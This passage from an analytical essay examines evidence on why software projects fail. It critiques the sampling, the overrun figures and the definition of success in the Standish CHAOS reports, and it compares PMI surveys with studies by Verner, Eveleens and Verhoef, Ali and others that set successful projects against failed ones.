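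The table's seventeen percentages add up to 427%, but the total could not exceed 300% if nobody chose more than three answers. Either many people gave more than three answers or PMI calculated the percentages in a way it doesn't explain. If the percentages are taken at face value, requirements gathering received about 8% of all the answers (35 out of 427). Standish's 13.1% for incomplete requirements was also a share of answers, so it is better compared with the 8% than with the 35%.

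A change in objectives will usually change the requirements too, so the total for requirements again depends on which causes one counts as requirements problems. PMI's percentages, unlike Standish's, can't simply be added, because one respondent could select both causes.

The 2018 survey also suggests that most projects with scope creep, or uncontrolled changes, don't fail. Respondents roughly estimated that 52% of recently completed projects had scope creep and that 15% were deemed failures. Even if every failed project had scope creep, another 37% of projects had it and were not failures.

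PMI named executive sponsorship as the top driver of success, citing what it called a rigorous statistical analysis, which it did not print. It didn't treat the list of causes as its main result, and in that list inadequate sponsor support was only joint ninth, at 26%. Among the weakest organisations, 41% named it, against 17% of the strongest. PMI gave no such split for requirements gathering, so the survey doesn't show whether organisations that fail more often are also more likely to blame requirements.

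Parveen, Arora and colleagues (2026) still cite the 2018 figure of 35% in *Req-Space* to motivate a tool for reviewing requirements. They accurately report it as a share of respondents and note that such findings indicate practical concerns but don't show whether a tool works.

### PMI and others in 2025 and 2026

In its recent surveys, PMI has turned to other explanations. For its 2025 report *Step Up*, PMI and the research firm Kantar surveyed more than 5,800 people. The report promotes a mindset that PMI calls M.O.R.E., for managing perceptions, owning success, relentlessly reassessing and expanding perspective. A post by PMI (2025) about the results recommends PMI's own course on the subject.

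In 2026, PMI attributed project failure to complexity. Its *Why Complex Projects Fail* (2026) reports that 31% of complex projects fail to achieve the full scope of their intended benefits. PMI's *Pulse of the Profession 2026* says more harshly that about a third of complex projects "fail". The announcement groups the sources of complexity under organisations, their environment and people, with examples such as unclear governance, new regulations and office politics. The examples don't include poor requirements, but they do include misaligned objectives, which could easily lead to poor requirements.

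*Which page of the 2026 Pulse of the Profession matters most*, a September 2026 post on a website for project managers, gives more detail. PMI surveyed 2,023 project professionals and 511 senior leaders in 35 countries, and weighted the sample to match its own database. Among the leaders, 57% named faster technology and tool cycles as a cause of complexity, compared with 45% of the professionals. The professionals were more likely to mention the growing number of stakeholders. A survey's ranking of causes therefore depends partly on who answers it, and Standish surveyed only executives in 1994.

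PMI reported in 2026 that projects succeeded 88% of the time when teams handled complexity very effectively, against 14% when they handled it poorly. This comparison is close to circular, because people who know that a project succeeded are likely to say that the team handled its difficulties well.

Smaller companies publish failure studies too. Sonatafy Technology's *Why Software Projects Fail* (2026) presents a "failure index" based on 48 stories of failure from 195 episodes of a podcast for software leaders. The stories come from guests who agreed to appear, and the index has no comparison group of successful projects.

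A survey sponsor's interest matters less when the result is bad for its business. The post on PMI's 2026 survey cites a figure in the appendix that compares practices among above-average and below-average performers. The gap between the two groups was ten percentage points for agreement with the project sponsor at the start of a project, three for formal training or coursework, which PMI sells, and zero for reading and self-study.

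## Disputes over sampling and the definition of failure

The best-known criticisms of the CHAOS reports are about how often projects fail and how far they overrun, and hardly discuss the list of causes. These criticisms still matter for that list, because the opinions about causes came from the same survey and because Standish asked executives to explain an outcome it had defined in an unusual way.

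### The 189% overrun

Jorgensen and Molokken-Ostvold, two Norwegian researchers who study cost estimation, tried to find out what Standish meant by an average cost overrun of 189%. They found three descriptions that can't all be true. In a magazine article of January 1995, Johnson wrote that 52.7% of projects (the challenged ones) would overrun their estimates by 189%. On the next page he gave 189% as the average for challenged and cancelled projects combined, without explaining how to calculate the overrun of a cancelled project. Elsewhere, Standish wrote that the challenged projects would cost 189% of their estimates, which is an overrun of 89%.

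Readers were also confused about the figure. In a random sample of 50 web documents that quoted it, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold found that half described it as a 189% overrun and half used wording that amounts to 89%. Only 6% of the documents made clear that the average was for challenged projects alone.

Standish's table of overruns can be used to check which reading is right. The calculation below multiplies a value near the middle of each band by the band's share of the responses. The top band has no upper limit, so the calculation uses a range of values for it.

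| Cost overrun | Share of responses | Value used | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 15.5% | 10% | 1.6 |
| 21–50% | 31.5% | 35% | 11.0 |
| 51–100% | 29.6% | 75% | 22.2 |
| 101–200% | 10.2% | 150% | 15.3 |
| 201–400% | 8.8% | 300% | 26.4 |
| Over 400% | 4.4% | 400–500% | 17.6–22.0 |
| Total | 100.0% | | 94.1–98.5 |

So the average overrun was probably near 94–98%. It could also have been 89%, if projects tended to fall in the lower part of each band. An average of 189% is barely possible, because projects in the top band would have had to overrun by about 2,560% on average, costing more than 26 times their estimates. Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold did a similar calculation and got a figure close to 89%.

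The schedule figures show a similar discrepancy. The Standish Group gave an average of 222% for time, but the same method applied to its table of time overruns gives about 115%. Its cost and time averages are therefore both roughly 100 points too high to be overruns, as one would expect if Standish had included the original estimate in the total. The same problem appears in the text, where Standish says that almost a third of projects had cost overruns of 150 to 200%. In the table, only 10.2% of responses fall between 101 and 200%. The claim would fit the 29.6% in the row for 51–100%, since those projects cost roughly 150 to 200% of their estimates.

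Standish may have averaged the figures in another way that it didn't describe, but a mix-up is more likely. By 2001 Standish was writing that cost overruns had fallen from "189% over the original cost estimates" to 45%. If the first number should have been 89%, overruns had halved, a good but much less dramatic improvement.

Even 89% is far above the overruns other researchers had found. Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold list three peer-reviewed surveys, from 1984, 1988 and 1992, with typical cost overruns of 34%, 33% and 33%. These surveys included successful projects, which Standish left out of its average, but that difference can't explain much of the gap. Successes were only 16.2% of Standish's projects, so counting them as having no overrun would lower 89% to about 75%.

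Project size might explain some of the difference in reported overruns. According to Moløkken and Jørgensen, the projects in the 1984 survey cost $103,000 on average, whereas Standish's averages ranged from $434,000 in small companies to over $2.3 million in large ones. But the projects in the 1988 survey were fairly large, averaging 102 person-months, and they overran by only 33%. None of the three surveys used a random sample, and managers may play down their own overruns, so 33% could be too low.

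Another possible explanation is that Standish's questionnaire seems to have had no option for projects that cost less than planned, so their managers apparently had to tick "less than 20% overrun". This would push the average up, but by less than five points even if every project in that band had really come in 20% under budget.

The inflated industry average of 189% did some harm. Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold describe a project that cost about two and a half times its estimate but was reported as not so bad by comparison. A consultancy also compared itself with the average and concluded that it was among the elite of software developers.

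### Failure stories

The most damaging evidence critics found was Standish's own account, in the 2003 edition of *CHAOS Chronicles*, of how it recruited people for the 1994 survey. Standish called and mailed a random sample of top IT executives, "asking them to share failure stories". If executives with no failures to share didn't respond, the survey would overstate failure however many people answered it.

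When Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold asked Standish how it chose its projects, Standish replied that answering would be like giving away its business for free. It had answered an earlier inquiry by saying that such details were "business secrets". The two researchers wrote that the 189% figure might be valid and merely hard to interpret, but that people should doubt it until Standish disclosed its methods.

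Glass wrote in Communications of the ACM in August 2006 that most academic and industry research was largely inconsistent with Standish's findings, and that Standish had repeatedly rebuffed researchers who asked where its data came from. His evidence for bias was the sentence about failure stories, which he took from Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold, so the two criticisms are not independent on this point. Glass also admitted that "we don't really know" whether the study was biased, since nobody outside Standish could tell how much of it relied on that first request for failure stories.

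Figures in the 1994 report suggest that the sampling bias was not total. The 365 respondents reported on 8,380 applications, or about 23 each, so each was presumably describing most of a department's work, and 16.2% of the projects were successes. But these figures only address bias in how respondents chose their projects. The sample would still be biased if the executives who replied ran worse departments than those who didn't.

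That same month, Hartmann asked Johnson in *Jim Johnson of the Standish Group* whether Standish looked for companies with spectacular failures. Johnson said it did so for case studies, but "we're not asking for 'failure' projects" in the surveys. He said the original study was a mass mailing and "perhaps somewhat random because of the low response level it received". Hartmann didn't read him the sentence about failure stories, and Johnson didn't explain it.

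A low response rate makes a sample less random, because the few people who answer may differ from the many who don't. Johnson didn't say how many letters went out, so his response rate can't be calculated. The published response rates for the 1988 and 1992 postal surveys were about 23% and 24%.

Johnson also said that Standish gave people money or a gift for completing a survey, so that the respondents wouldn't only be those who wanted to influence the result. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't correct the bias from a letter that asks for failures. By 2006 Standish was recruiting from a database of about 3,000 members, who had to meet entry criteria. Johnson conceded that companies might join because they had problems, but thought it more likely that they joined to see the data. He excluded software vendors and consultants from the sample, so the failure rates don't cover companies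 like Microsoft.

Johnson said that Standish's methodology had "always been public", but also that Standish wouldn't let anyone see the real data. The first claim is partly true, since Moløkken and Jørgensen had been able to read the questionnaire on Standish's website. And companies would hardly report their failures if Standish might publish their names. But Standish could have explained how it drew its sample and what it meant by an overrun without naming any company. In 2016, Johnson and Mulder confirmed that Standish had allowed no outside access to its data for 22 years, and announced that universities joining a new consortium would be able to use it.

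Standish reported average cost overruns of 189% in 1994, 142% in 1996, 69% in 1998, 45% in 2000 and 43% in 2002. Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold found it hard to believe that the industry had improved from 142% to 69% in two years. They suggested that Standish's samples might have become more representative and less dependent on failure stories.

Standish was also puzzled. InfoQ reported that Johnson and his colleagues held back the 1996 survey while they investigated why failures had risen from 31% to 40% while overruns had fallen. Johnson attributed the shift to real changes in how companies planned and ran projects in the mid-1990s. He could be right, but without the data nobody else can tell whether the industry or the sample changed.

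### Success as accurate forecasting

Even a perfect sample would not have fixed the problem with the definitions. Standish's three conditions for success (time, budget and features) all compare the result with a forecast. *Success and failure in software project management* (McGee's Musings, 2003) reproduced a post by the software writer Martin Fowler, who pointed out that Windows 95 was horribly late and a huge success for Microsoft. Fowler argued that when a project is late or over budget, it is the estimate that has failed.

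Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef, of VU University Amsterdam, turned this complaint into a test. In *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, published in 2010, they rewrote Standish's definitions as forecast-to-actual ratios, in which the forecast is divided by the final value. A project is successful if

forecast cost / actual cost ≥ 1

forecast time / actual time ≥ 1

forecast features / actual features ≤ 1

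The third inequality sign points the other way because a project may deliver more features than promised but may not go over budget. A finished project that fails any of these conditions counts as challenged.

Writing the definition as a ratio of forecast to actual cost shows that it is one-sided. A project forecast to cost $100,000 that costs $101,000 has a ratio of 0.99 and counts as challenged. One forecast to cost $1 million that costs $100,000 has a ratio of 10 and counts as successful, although the forecast was useless.

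In a set of slides from 2009, Eveleens illustrated the consequences with a bicycle ride. The cyclist has been riding for 7 hours and expects to need another 4.5, for a total of 11.5, when his partner calls to ask how long he will be gone. He can give this honest forecast, say 13 hours to be sure of keeping his word, or say 10.5 to sound encouraging. The ride takes 11.25 hours whatever he says, so he is on time with the honest and cautious forecasts but late with the hopeful one.

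Eveleens and Verhoef then applied the definitions to 5,457 forecasts for 1,211 real projects, together worth hundreds of millions of euros. Many of the forecasts were revisions made during a project. The data came from Landmark Graphics, which makes software for the oil and gas industry, and two anonymous organisations, called X and Y.

| Organisation | Projects | Forecast of | Median deviation from the actual value | "Successful" by Standish's definition |
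|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 867 | Cost | 233% | 67% |
| Y | 140 | Cost | 12% | 59%, or 35% if features count too |
| Landmark Graphics | 121 | Duration | 21% | 5.8% |

X had by far the worst forecasts and the best success rate. A forecast can miss by 233% only if it is too high, because a forecast of zero misses by 100%. X judged its projects by whether they stayed within budget, so its managers added enormous safety margins. Using Standish's success rate as a target would give managers the same incentive.

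Y's forecasts were good, sometimes a little high and sometimes a little low, but the projects with low forecasts did not count as successes. Landmark's forecasts were also fairly accurate, but it nearly always underestimated how long its projects would take, so only about seven of its 121 projects counted as successes. If Landmark had overestimated by the same proportion, 94.2% would have counted as successes, with no change in the staff, the software or the time taken.

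A success rate as low as Standish's 16.2% doesn't necessarily mean that people did their jobs badly. A company with unbiased forecasts would meet each of the three conditions about half the time. If the conditions were independent, only one project in eight, or 12.5%, would meet all three. They aren't independent, since late projects also tend to cost more, so the true rate would be higher. The industry of 1994 was clearly less accurate than Y, however, because 53% of the responses in Standish's table reported cost overruns of more than 50%.

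Eveleens and Verhoef showed that the success rate can be anything from 6% to 94%, depending on whether people pad their forecasts. Standish averaged the results of hundreds of companies without knowing how much padding each had used, so Eveleens and Verhoef called its figures meaningless. They didn't have Standish's data, and the industry's success rate can't be inferred from the three organisations they studied.

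Standish itself reported in 2001 that IT executives padded their estimates, taking their best estimate, multiplying it by two and adding a half. It concluded that most successful projects were already 150% over budget before they began, and that time, cost and function had become "questionable metrics", but it continued to use them. devcatharsis' *One more study, the same old facts* (2007) quoted Johnson on projects with labour costs of over $10 million, of which only 3% succeeded. He suggested that even those had succeeded because "they overestimated their budget, not because they were managed properly".

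Perhaps Johnson's best defence is that Standish did not apply its definitions mechanically. He told Hartmann that Standish had to watch for overstated budgets, that it always asked how "a reasonable person" would categorise a project, and that a project could break all three conditions for success and still count as one. He also thought it misleading to group challenged projects with failed ones, because a project that overran by $1 million might still be worth the money. If Standish really worked this way, its figures may be more sensible than the critics believed, but its published definition wasn't the one it used, and no other researcher could repeat the study.

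### The definition changes in 2015

Standish kept its printed definition of success for a long time, using almost the same words in its 1999 and 2001 reports. It was less consistent about challenged projects. The 2001 report defines them on one page as late, over budget and short of features, and on another as late, over budget "and/or" lacking critical features. *How to spot a failing project*, an article that quotes Johnson on the results for 2006, still describes complete success as including all the originally specified features.

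In 2015 Standish changed its definition of success. Jennifer Lynch of Standish said in InfoQ's *Standish Group 2015 Chaos Report* (2015) that success now meant on time and on budget "with a satisfactory result". She explained that Standish had seen many projects that met the old conditions but returned no value and left the users and the sponsor unsatisfied. Johnson and Mulder used a similar definition a year later, with "satisfied customers" in place of a satisfactory result.

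This answers part of the criticism, because users care more about whether a system helps them than about whether it matches a document, and the two can differ widely. In the 1984 survey, managers reported that 72% of users were satisfied or very satisfied with what the software did, whereas Standish found that only 7.3% of challenged projects had all their planned features. Managers may overstate their users' satisfaction, however. Budget and schedule also stayed in the definition, so padding the estimates still makes a project more likely to count as a success. Standish recalculated the previous five years of results for the 2015 report, but success rates in older editions use the old definition and aren't comparable with the new ones.

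### When a changed requirement counts as failure

None of the critics tested the ranking of causes, but the sampling problem also affects it, because executives who answered a request for failure stories also gave the opinions about why projects fail. The definition of success is another problem that a better sample would not fix.

Suppose a company orders a meeting scheduler that also books rooms, then discovers halfway through the project that another of its programs already books them. The team drops the feature and finishes early and under budget, and everybody is pleased. Under the 1994 definition, the project is challenged rather than successful because it lacks a feature that was initially specified. If the company asks for automatic reminders instead and gladly pays extra for them, the project is still challenged because it goes over its original budget.

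So failure is partly defined by changing requirements. If 50 of 100 such projects change their requirements, always for the better and in one of these two ways, all 50 are challenged by definition. If 20 of the others run late for unrelated reasons, there are 70 challenged projects, and 50 of them (71%) had changing requirements. None of the 30 successes did. Even a researcher with a comparison group would conclude that changing requirements cause failure, although the changes in this example did no harm.

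When requirements are incomplete, the definition can also err in the opposite direction. If nobody thinks of reminders until the scheduler is finished, the team may deliver everything in the specification on time and on budget. The project then counts as a success, even though its users have a program that waits forever for replies. If somebody notices the gap earlier and the team fills it, the project may well go over budget and count as challenged, so fixing the problem can lead to a worse rating. The definition also favors short specifications, because a team that promises little can easily deliver all of it.

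It is hard to say how much this affected the 1994 answers. Changing requirements ranked third among the causes of challenged projects but sixth among those of cancelled projects. The overlap doesn't arise in the same way for cancelled projects, since a project doesn't count as cancelled just because it gained or lost a feature. The lower ranking is consistent with the overlap having had an effect, but the difference probably reflects only a handful of answers and could be chance. Executives may also have ignored Standish's definition and just thought of projects that went badly.

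Standish's definition marks projects down for delivering less than they specified, but the Standish Group (1999) warned that projects become expensive by adding features "that are rarely or never used", and recommended scaling them down. InfoQ's *Jim Johnson, Creator of the CHAOS Chronicles* quotes a Standish figure that 45% of developed features are never used, and credits it to the 1994 report, which doesn't contain it. If the figure is roughly right, many projects would have done better to deliver less than they had specified.

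In 2006, Hartmann asked Johnson how anyone could say that a project had delivered its planned scope if the team kept changing the plan. Johnson called it a good question and talked about companies such as Google and Amazon, which released whatever was ready every two weeks. He didn't say how Standish would classify such projects. Gordon Divitt, an executive who had attended Standish's events for years and joined the interview, described leaving the least valuable features until last and perhaps never building them, "so you didn't need them after all".

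The overlap may also explain part of Standish's most consistent finding, that small projects succeed far more often than large ones. Requirements have little time to change in a three-month project. In Coding Horror's *The Long, Dismal History of Software Project Failure*, Johnson credits the rise in success rates mainly to smaller projects, and calls it a major step forward that teams no longer define all the requirements at the start. Small projects are probably easier to run, but they would score better on Standish's test even if they weren't, because less happens between the forecast and the result.

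Since 2015, Standish can still count a project as a success if the team drops an unneeded feature, provided the result is satisfactory. A team that adds a useful feature is no better off than under the earlier definition, unless the company also revises the budget and Standish accepts the revision. To find out whether changing requirements do harm, researchers need a measure of success that doesn't depend on the original plan, such as whether people are using the system a year later. GAO's 1979 table came closer to this than the CHAOS reports did, because it sorted the software by whether anybody had been able to use it.

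## Studies that compare successful projects with failed ones

Suppose 20 of 100 software projects failed, and the requirements were incomplete in 16 of the 20 failures and 64 of the 80 successes. A researcher who compares the two groups can see that 20% of projects failed whether or not their requirements were complete, so incomplete requirements made no difference.

Studying successful projects only helps if people describe them as accurately as failed ones. Someone whose project went well has little reason to dwell on what the specification lacked. Suppose people forget the gaps in the requirements for a quarter of those 64 successful projects. The researcher now counts 48 successes with incomplete requirements and 32 with complete ones, and the failure rates become 25% (16 of 64) and 11% (4 of 36). Incomplete requirements then appear to more than double the risk of failure, but only because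 people forgot the gaps in projects that succeeded.

The answers also depend on whom the researcher asks. For *What went wrong?*, Whittaker (1999) sent a questionnaire to Canada's 1,450 leading public and private institutions, and those that replied mostly blamed poor planning, a weak business case and too little support from top management. Narciso Cerpa and June Verner surveyed developers and got many complaints that customers hadn't made enough time to discuss requirements. Customers on the same projects might say that the developers never asked them.

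In *Why Did Your Project Fail?* (2009), Cerpa and Verner report that project managers assured them "time and again" that a project had been a success, even if it had produced none of the planned benefits. The developers were much more likely to call it a failure. A respondent's job can therefore affect which projects a study counts as failures.

### 164 projects in America and Australia

In *Requirements Engineering and Software Project Success* (2005), Verner, Cox and colleagues asked 143 practitioners the same yes-or-no questions about 164 projects. At a large American financial organisation, 21 people each answered for one successful project and one failed one. The others each described one project, 80 in the north-eastern United States and 42 in Sydney. The researchers chose practitioners they knew, so the sample isn't random. Respondents decided for themselves whether a project had succeeded,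 and they rated 66% of the projects as successes.

The success rates in the table follow from the published percentages, ignoring any questions that people left blank.

| Question | "Yes" among successes | "Yes" among failures | Success rate if yes | Success rate if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements complete and accurate at the start? | 47% | 25% | 78% | 58% |
| Requirements good overall? | 81% | 28% | 85% | 34% |
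| Requirements managed effectively? | 86% | 35% | 83% | 29% |
| Delivery decision made with appropriate requirements information? | 67% | 20% | 87% | 44% |
| Scope increased during the project? | 61% | 74% | 62% | 74% |
| High level of customer or user involvement? | 80% | 47% | 77% | 42% |
| Senior sponsorship lasted throughout? | 80% | 50% | 76% | 44% |

These results support the popular claim, because the failed projects had worse requirements than the successful ones. But the gap for requirements that were complete at the start is only 20 points, smaller than the gap for user involvement or for lasting sponsorship, and 58% of the projects that began without complete requirements still succeeded.

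Verner and colleagues asked whether projects that started with incomplete requirements completed them later. Many did, and about 83% of those succeeded, slightly more than the 78% for projects with complete requirements from the beginning. Only about 26% of the projects that never completed their requirements succeeded. On these figures, a team can start without a full specification but needs to work out the requirements eventually.

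The 26% probably overstates the danger, since failure can also leave requirements incomplete. If a company cancels a project halfway through, or the team breaks up, nobody finishes the specification.

Hindsight is a serious problem for questions that ask for a judgment, such as whether the requirements were good. Answers to some more factual questions barely differed between successful and failed projects. Teams used a specific method to gather requirements in 53% of the successes and 50% of the failures, and the project manager knew the application area in 69% of both. But 77% of successful projects had kept their requirements in one central place, compared with 44% of failed ones. Hindsight seems unlikely to explain that gap, though keeping requirements in one place may simply be a sign of an orderly team.

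Scope growth, the closest thing in the survey to changing requirements, had no statistically significant association with failure. It was more common in the failed projects, so a larger sample might have shown an effect, but scope also grew in 61% of the successful projects.

Verner and colleagues write in their abstract that good requirements and effective requirements management together predicted the outcome of 93% of projects, but their results section gives that figure for successful projects only. The two factors correctly predicted 59% of failures and 83% of all project outcomes. Guessing "success" every time would have been right for about 66% of projects, so the two factors improve prediction, but they miss about two in five failures.

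The Software Practitioner (2006) reported a later talk by Verner on about 400 projects in the United States, Australia and Chile. She reached much the same conclusion, that a project needs requirements to succeed, but not necessarily early, and that projects often go on successfully for some time with unclear requirements.

Requirements also appear in other comparisons, though seldom as the only factor. *Factors that Affect Software Systems Development Project Outcomes* (2021) tabulates earlier studies, including a survey in the United States and Europe that linked abandoned projects to changing requirements, politics, unrealistic deadlines, missing expertise and a lack of top management support. For a survey in the UK and New Zealand, the table lists management support, planning, user participation and conflict within the team, but no requirements factor. In one of the American surveys,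 stable requirements were associated with success, but the survey defined success as finishing "on time, to budget and to specifications", so its measure overlaps with changing requirements in the same way as Standish's.

### Cancelled projects and tangled causes

Cerpa and Verner collected usable questionnaires on 235 projects from the same kinds of respondents but analysed only the 70 failures, although they could have used the other projects for comparison. In 73% of the failures, the delivery decision was made with inadequate requirements. Like the 16 out of 20 in the opening example, this figure alone doesn't show whether the problem was less common in successful projects. In the 2005 survey, 80% of failures had the problem, compared with only 33% of successes. The samples probably overlap, so this isn't independent confirmation, but it does suggest that the 73% reflects a real difference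 between failed and successful projects.

All 70 failed projects had several problems. In 76% of them, the delivery date had affected the development process and somebody had underestimated the work. In 56%, the team had also neglected to reassess or manage its risks, and 46% had all three of these problems and also gave staff no reward for working long hours. When causes overlap this much, the one a respondent names as "the main cause" depends partly on which comes to mind first.

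The order of events is uncertain too. Cerpa and Verner wonder whether projects had inadequate requirements because they lacked staff to work them out, or lacked staff because managers had set the deadline without adequate requirements. They say they can't tell from their data. Lehtinen and colleagues (2014) traced the causes of failures at several software companies and also found that problems in one part of the work led to problems in another.

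Asking why a project was cancelled is slightly easier than asking why it failed, because people can agree on whether it was cancelled. Khaled El Emam and Güneş Koru surveyed IT departments worldwide over the web in 2005 and 2007. They found cancellation rates of 15.5% and 11.5% respectively, compared with Standish's 31.1% in 1994. In *A replicated survey of IT software project failures* (2008), they concluded that most projects deliver and that talk of a software crisis is perhaps exaggerated, though they still thought the overall failure rate was high for an applied discipline.

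*The risk factors affecting to the software quality failures* (2017), a study of the Sri Lankan software industry, reprints the reasons that El Emam and Koru's respondents gave in 2007. Only 18 people answered. Six (33%) named too many requirements and scope changes, and six named too little involvement by senior managers. Only one named too little involvement by users, which had come second on Standish's list for cancelled projects.

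Eighteen answers are too few to make any of these rankings reliable. The 95% confidence interval for requirements changes runs from 13% to 59%. The answers also don't show how many of the delivered projects had just as many changes.

Customers and suppliers sometimes cancel projects for reasons unrelated to software development. *A study in project failure*, published by BCS, the British professional body for computing, covers 214 European projects. Customers or suppliers cancelled 51 of them (23.8%). The study's list of business reasons includes poor requirements management, but it also includes a takeover of the client and a strategy that the business had replaced, which even a perfect specification wouldn't prevent.

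### Marking the specification instead of asking about it

Several researchers have examined the specification itself, which avoids relying on people's memories. Tetsuo Tamai and Mayumi Kamata began this work in a 2007 paper and continued it in *Impact of Requirements Quality on Project Success or Failure* (2009). They looked at how the parts of a specification, as defined in a 1998 IEEE standard, related to a project's success. Frattini, Fischbach and colleagues (2024) report in *Measuring the Fitness-for-Purpose of Requirements* that Tamai and Kamata measured success by time and cost overruns. A person who knows that a project succeeded may still rate its specification too generously.

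In Japan, Takeuchi, Ohsugi and colleagues applied a requirements scoring system to real development projects and found that the scores correlated with success or failure (*Verification of the effects of "quality scoring for requirement definitions"*, 2010). They were testing their own system, so someone else should test it before anyone relies on the result.

Knauss, El Boustani and Flohr, in *Investigating the Impact of Software Requirements Specification Quality on Project Success*, scored the specifications of roughly 40 student projects and compared the scores with customer satisfaction. They report a quality threshold that a specification should reach to be a sound basis for the project. If there is such a threshold, improving a specification helps up to that point and perhaps not much beyond it. Student projects are small and no jobs depend on them, so the threshold for a payroll system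 could be quite different.

### A poll of 600 engineers

*So Am I Dr. Frankenstein?* (Ali, 2024) reports a survey of 600 software engineers, 350 in the United States and 250 in the UK, about the last project they had encountered. A polling firm asked them whether the project was "successfully delivered on-time and on-budget, to a high standard of quality", and 481 said yes. They also answered six yes-or-no questions about how the project had worked. Projects with clear requirements before development began were 97% more likely to succeed.

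The survey asked people about their most recent project, which kept them from choosing their most memorable failure, and it covered both successes and failures. Standish's 1994 survey, which asked executives why projects fail, had neither advantage.

But "97% more likely" is a ratio, and it doesn't tell a reader how many projects succeeded. Ali reports that 92% of the British engineers and 88% of the Americans had clear requirements, which makes about 538 people with them and 62 without. If *p* is the success rate without clear requirements, the rate with them is 1.97*p*, and the successes must add up to 481:

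538 × 1.97*p* + 62 × *p* = 481

This gives *p* ≈ 43%, and 1.97*p* ≈ 84%. The same calculation works for the other practices. The results are approximate because Ali's percentages are rounded.

| Practice | Engineers reporting it | Success rate with it | Success rate without it | Ali's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear requirements before development | about 540 | 84% | 43% | +97% |
| Freedom to discuss and address problems | about 510 | 86% | 46% | +87% |
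| Requirements based on the real-world problem | about 510 | 85% | 55% | +54% |
| Complete specification before development | about 510 | 84% | 56% | +50% |
| No significant late changes to requirements | about 230 | 84% | 78% | +7% |
| Working on one project at a time | about 400 | 79% | 82% | −3% |

The 43% comes from about 27 successes among 62 people. Allowing for the small group, the true figure for similar people is probably between 31% and 56%, so chance can't explain the gap.

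Unclear requirements still can't explain most of the failures, because few projects had them. About 84 of the 119 troubled projects, or 70%, had clear requirements. If the 62 projects without clear requirements had succeeded as often as the rest, there would have been roughly 25 fewer failures, about a fifth of the total. That estimate assumes unclear requirements caused the whole difference in success rates, which probably overstates their effect.

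The same engineer reported both a project's practices and its outcome, so their general opinion of the project may have coloured all the answers. The results are consistent with this, since success rates are similar for the four practices that any engineer would approve of, at 84–86% with them and 43–56% without. Working on one project at a time, which is a matter of fact and not particularly flattering, makes no significant difference. But the same pattern could appear if all four practices really help, and the poll can't separate the two explanations.

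The result for late changes is harder to dismiss, because the poll counted projects as successful only if they finished on budget, which puts projects that took on extra work at a disadvantage. About 370 engineers reported significant late changes, yet 78% of their projects succeeded. The difference of five or six points from the other projects is small enough to be chance. Like Verner's figures on scope, this is evidence against the half of the popular claim that concerns changing requirements.

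Ali was surprised that clear requirements seemed to help even when they changed late or didn't match the real-world problem. His explanation draws on loss aversion, the finding that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Before a project starts, people have little to lose by admitting a problem, so that is a good time to argue about requirements. This explanation is plausible, but a poll about requirements and outcomes doesn't test for loss aversion.

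Ali was also promoting a method, "Impact Engineering", which combines the first five practices in the table. He reports that projects using all five failed 10% of the time. The paper's text gives this as a 54% lower failure rate, and the table as 64%. He compares these projects with a group he calls "Agile Requirements Engineering", which had a failure rate of 65%. Its members had started without clear requirements or a complete specification and had then made significant late changes. Ali admits that people dispute whether these practices are agile, and many agile teams would consider them bad practice. His test statistic implies that the group contained only about 26 engineers.

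### Optimism, size and a few disasters

The strongest rival to bad requirements as an explanation for project failure is bad estimating. Suppose a director promises a system in eight months before anyone has worked out what it must do, and it needs twelve. The team is short of time, so it rushes the requirements, and it still finishes late. Researchers who study the project will find poor requirements, but a better specification would only have shown the director sooner that the date was impossible.

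Verner's surveys contain a good deal of evidence for this explanation. In her 2006 talk, she reported that 75% of projects were underestimated and none overestimated, and that in a third of projects the manager had no say in schedule or budget targets. Most of the projects with no schedule succeeded, as one would expect if failure often means missing an unrealistic date. In the United States, developers took part in estimating only when the requirements were poor. Verner speculated that those in charge were looking for someone to blame.

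But optimism, like requirements problems, can explain failure only if it is more common in failed projects than in successful ones, and the difference seems small. Cerpa and Verner found bad estimates in 81% of their failures, barely above the 75% for all projects in the talk. If about 30% of projects fail, as in their usable sample, then about 72% of the successes must have been underestimated too. The comparison is rough because the two samples aren't identical, but it suggests that most projects are underestimated and that most of those succeed anyway, perhaps because their estimates are only slightly too low.

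Setting a delivery date without adequate requirements information distinguishes failed projects from successful ones much better, and it is as much an estimating mistake as a requirements mistake. In 24 of the failed projects that Cerpa and Verner studied, the project manager had no input into the estimates, and in about 88% of those the requirements information was inadequate when the date was set. The best remedy might be to promise dates later, which would reduce failures without making specifications longer.

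Project size is a simpler explanation. According to *Overspend?*, both Standish and the researcher Capers Jones found almost no successes among projects costing more than $6 million. Size can also create a false link between requirements and failure. Suppose there are 100 small projects and 100 large ones, and that 10% of the small ones and 50% of the large ones fail, whatever their requirements are like. If 30 of the small projects and 80 of the large ones have incomplete requirements, then 43 of those 110 projects fail (39%), compared with 17 of the other 90 (19%). The failure rate is about twice as high among projects with incomplete requirements, even though incomplete requirements make no difference to projects of either size.

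Verner's respondents thought that project size had harmed the requirements in 52% of the failures and 31% of the successes, so size probably explains some of the gap between the two groups. It can't explain the whole gap in her survey, because 63% of the projects had fewer than ten people. Ali's six questions didn't cover size, so it could explain any amount of the gap in his poll.

*A Brief History of the Waterfall Model* cites a review of more than 5,400 IT projects, each costing over $15 million. On average, they ran 45% over budget and 7% over time, and delivered 56% less value than predicted. Incomplete requirements could explain the shortfall in value, because a system that doesn't meet people's needs is worth less to them. Optimistic predictions could explain it equally well, because people seeking that much money for a project have reason to predict large benefits.

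Jones (2004), writing in a magazine for defence software engineers, compared failed and successful projects and favoured management as the explanation. The failed projects were poor at planning, cost estimating, measurement, milestone tracking, change control and quality control, while the successful ones tended to be better than average in these areas. Jones stressed that all six belong to project management and not to technical staff. Change control, however, is largely deciding which altered requirements to accept. A supporter of the popular claim could take Jones's list as evidence that the handling of changes matters more than their number, and Verner's table also supports that reading.

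In a 2011 article in Harvard Business Review, Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier reported that 1,471 IT projects had overrun their budgets by 27% on average, but that one project in six had overrun by 200% on average. These projects alone contribute 33 points to the overall average (200 ÷ 6), so the other five in six must have come in slightly under budget on average. If this is right, the typical project has no great problem to explain, and the question is why a minority go so badly wrong.

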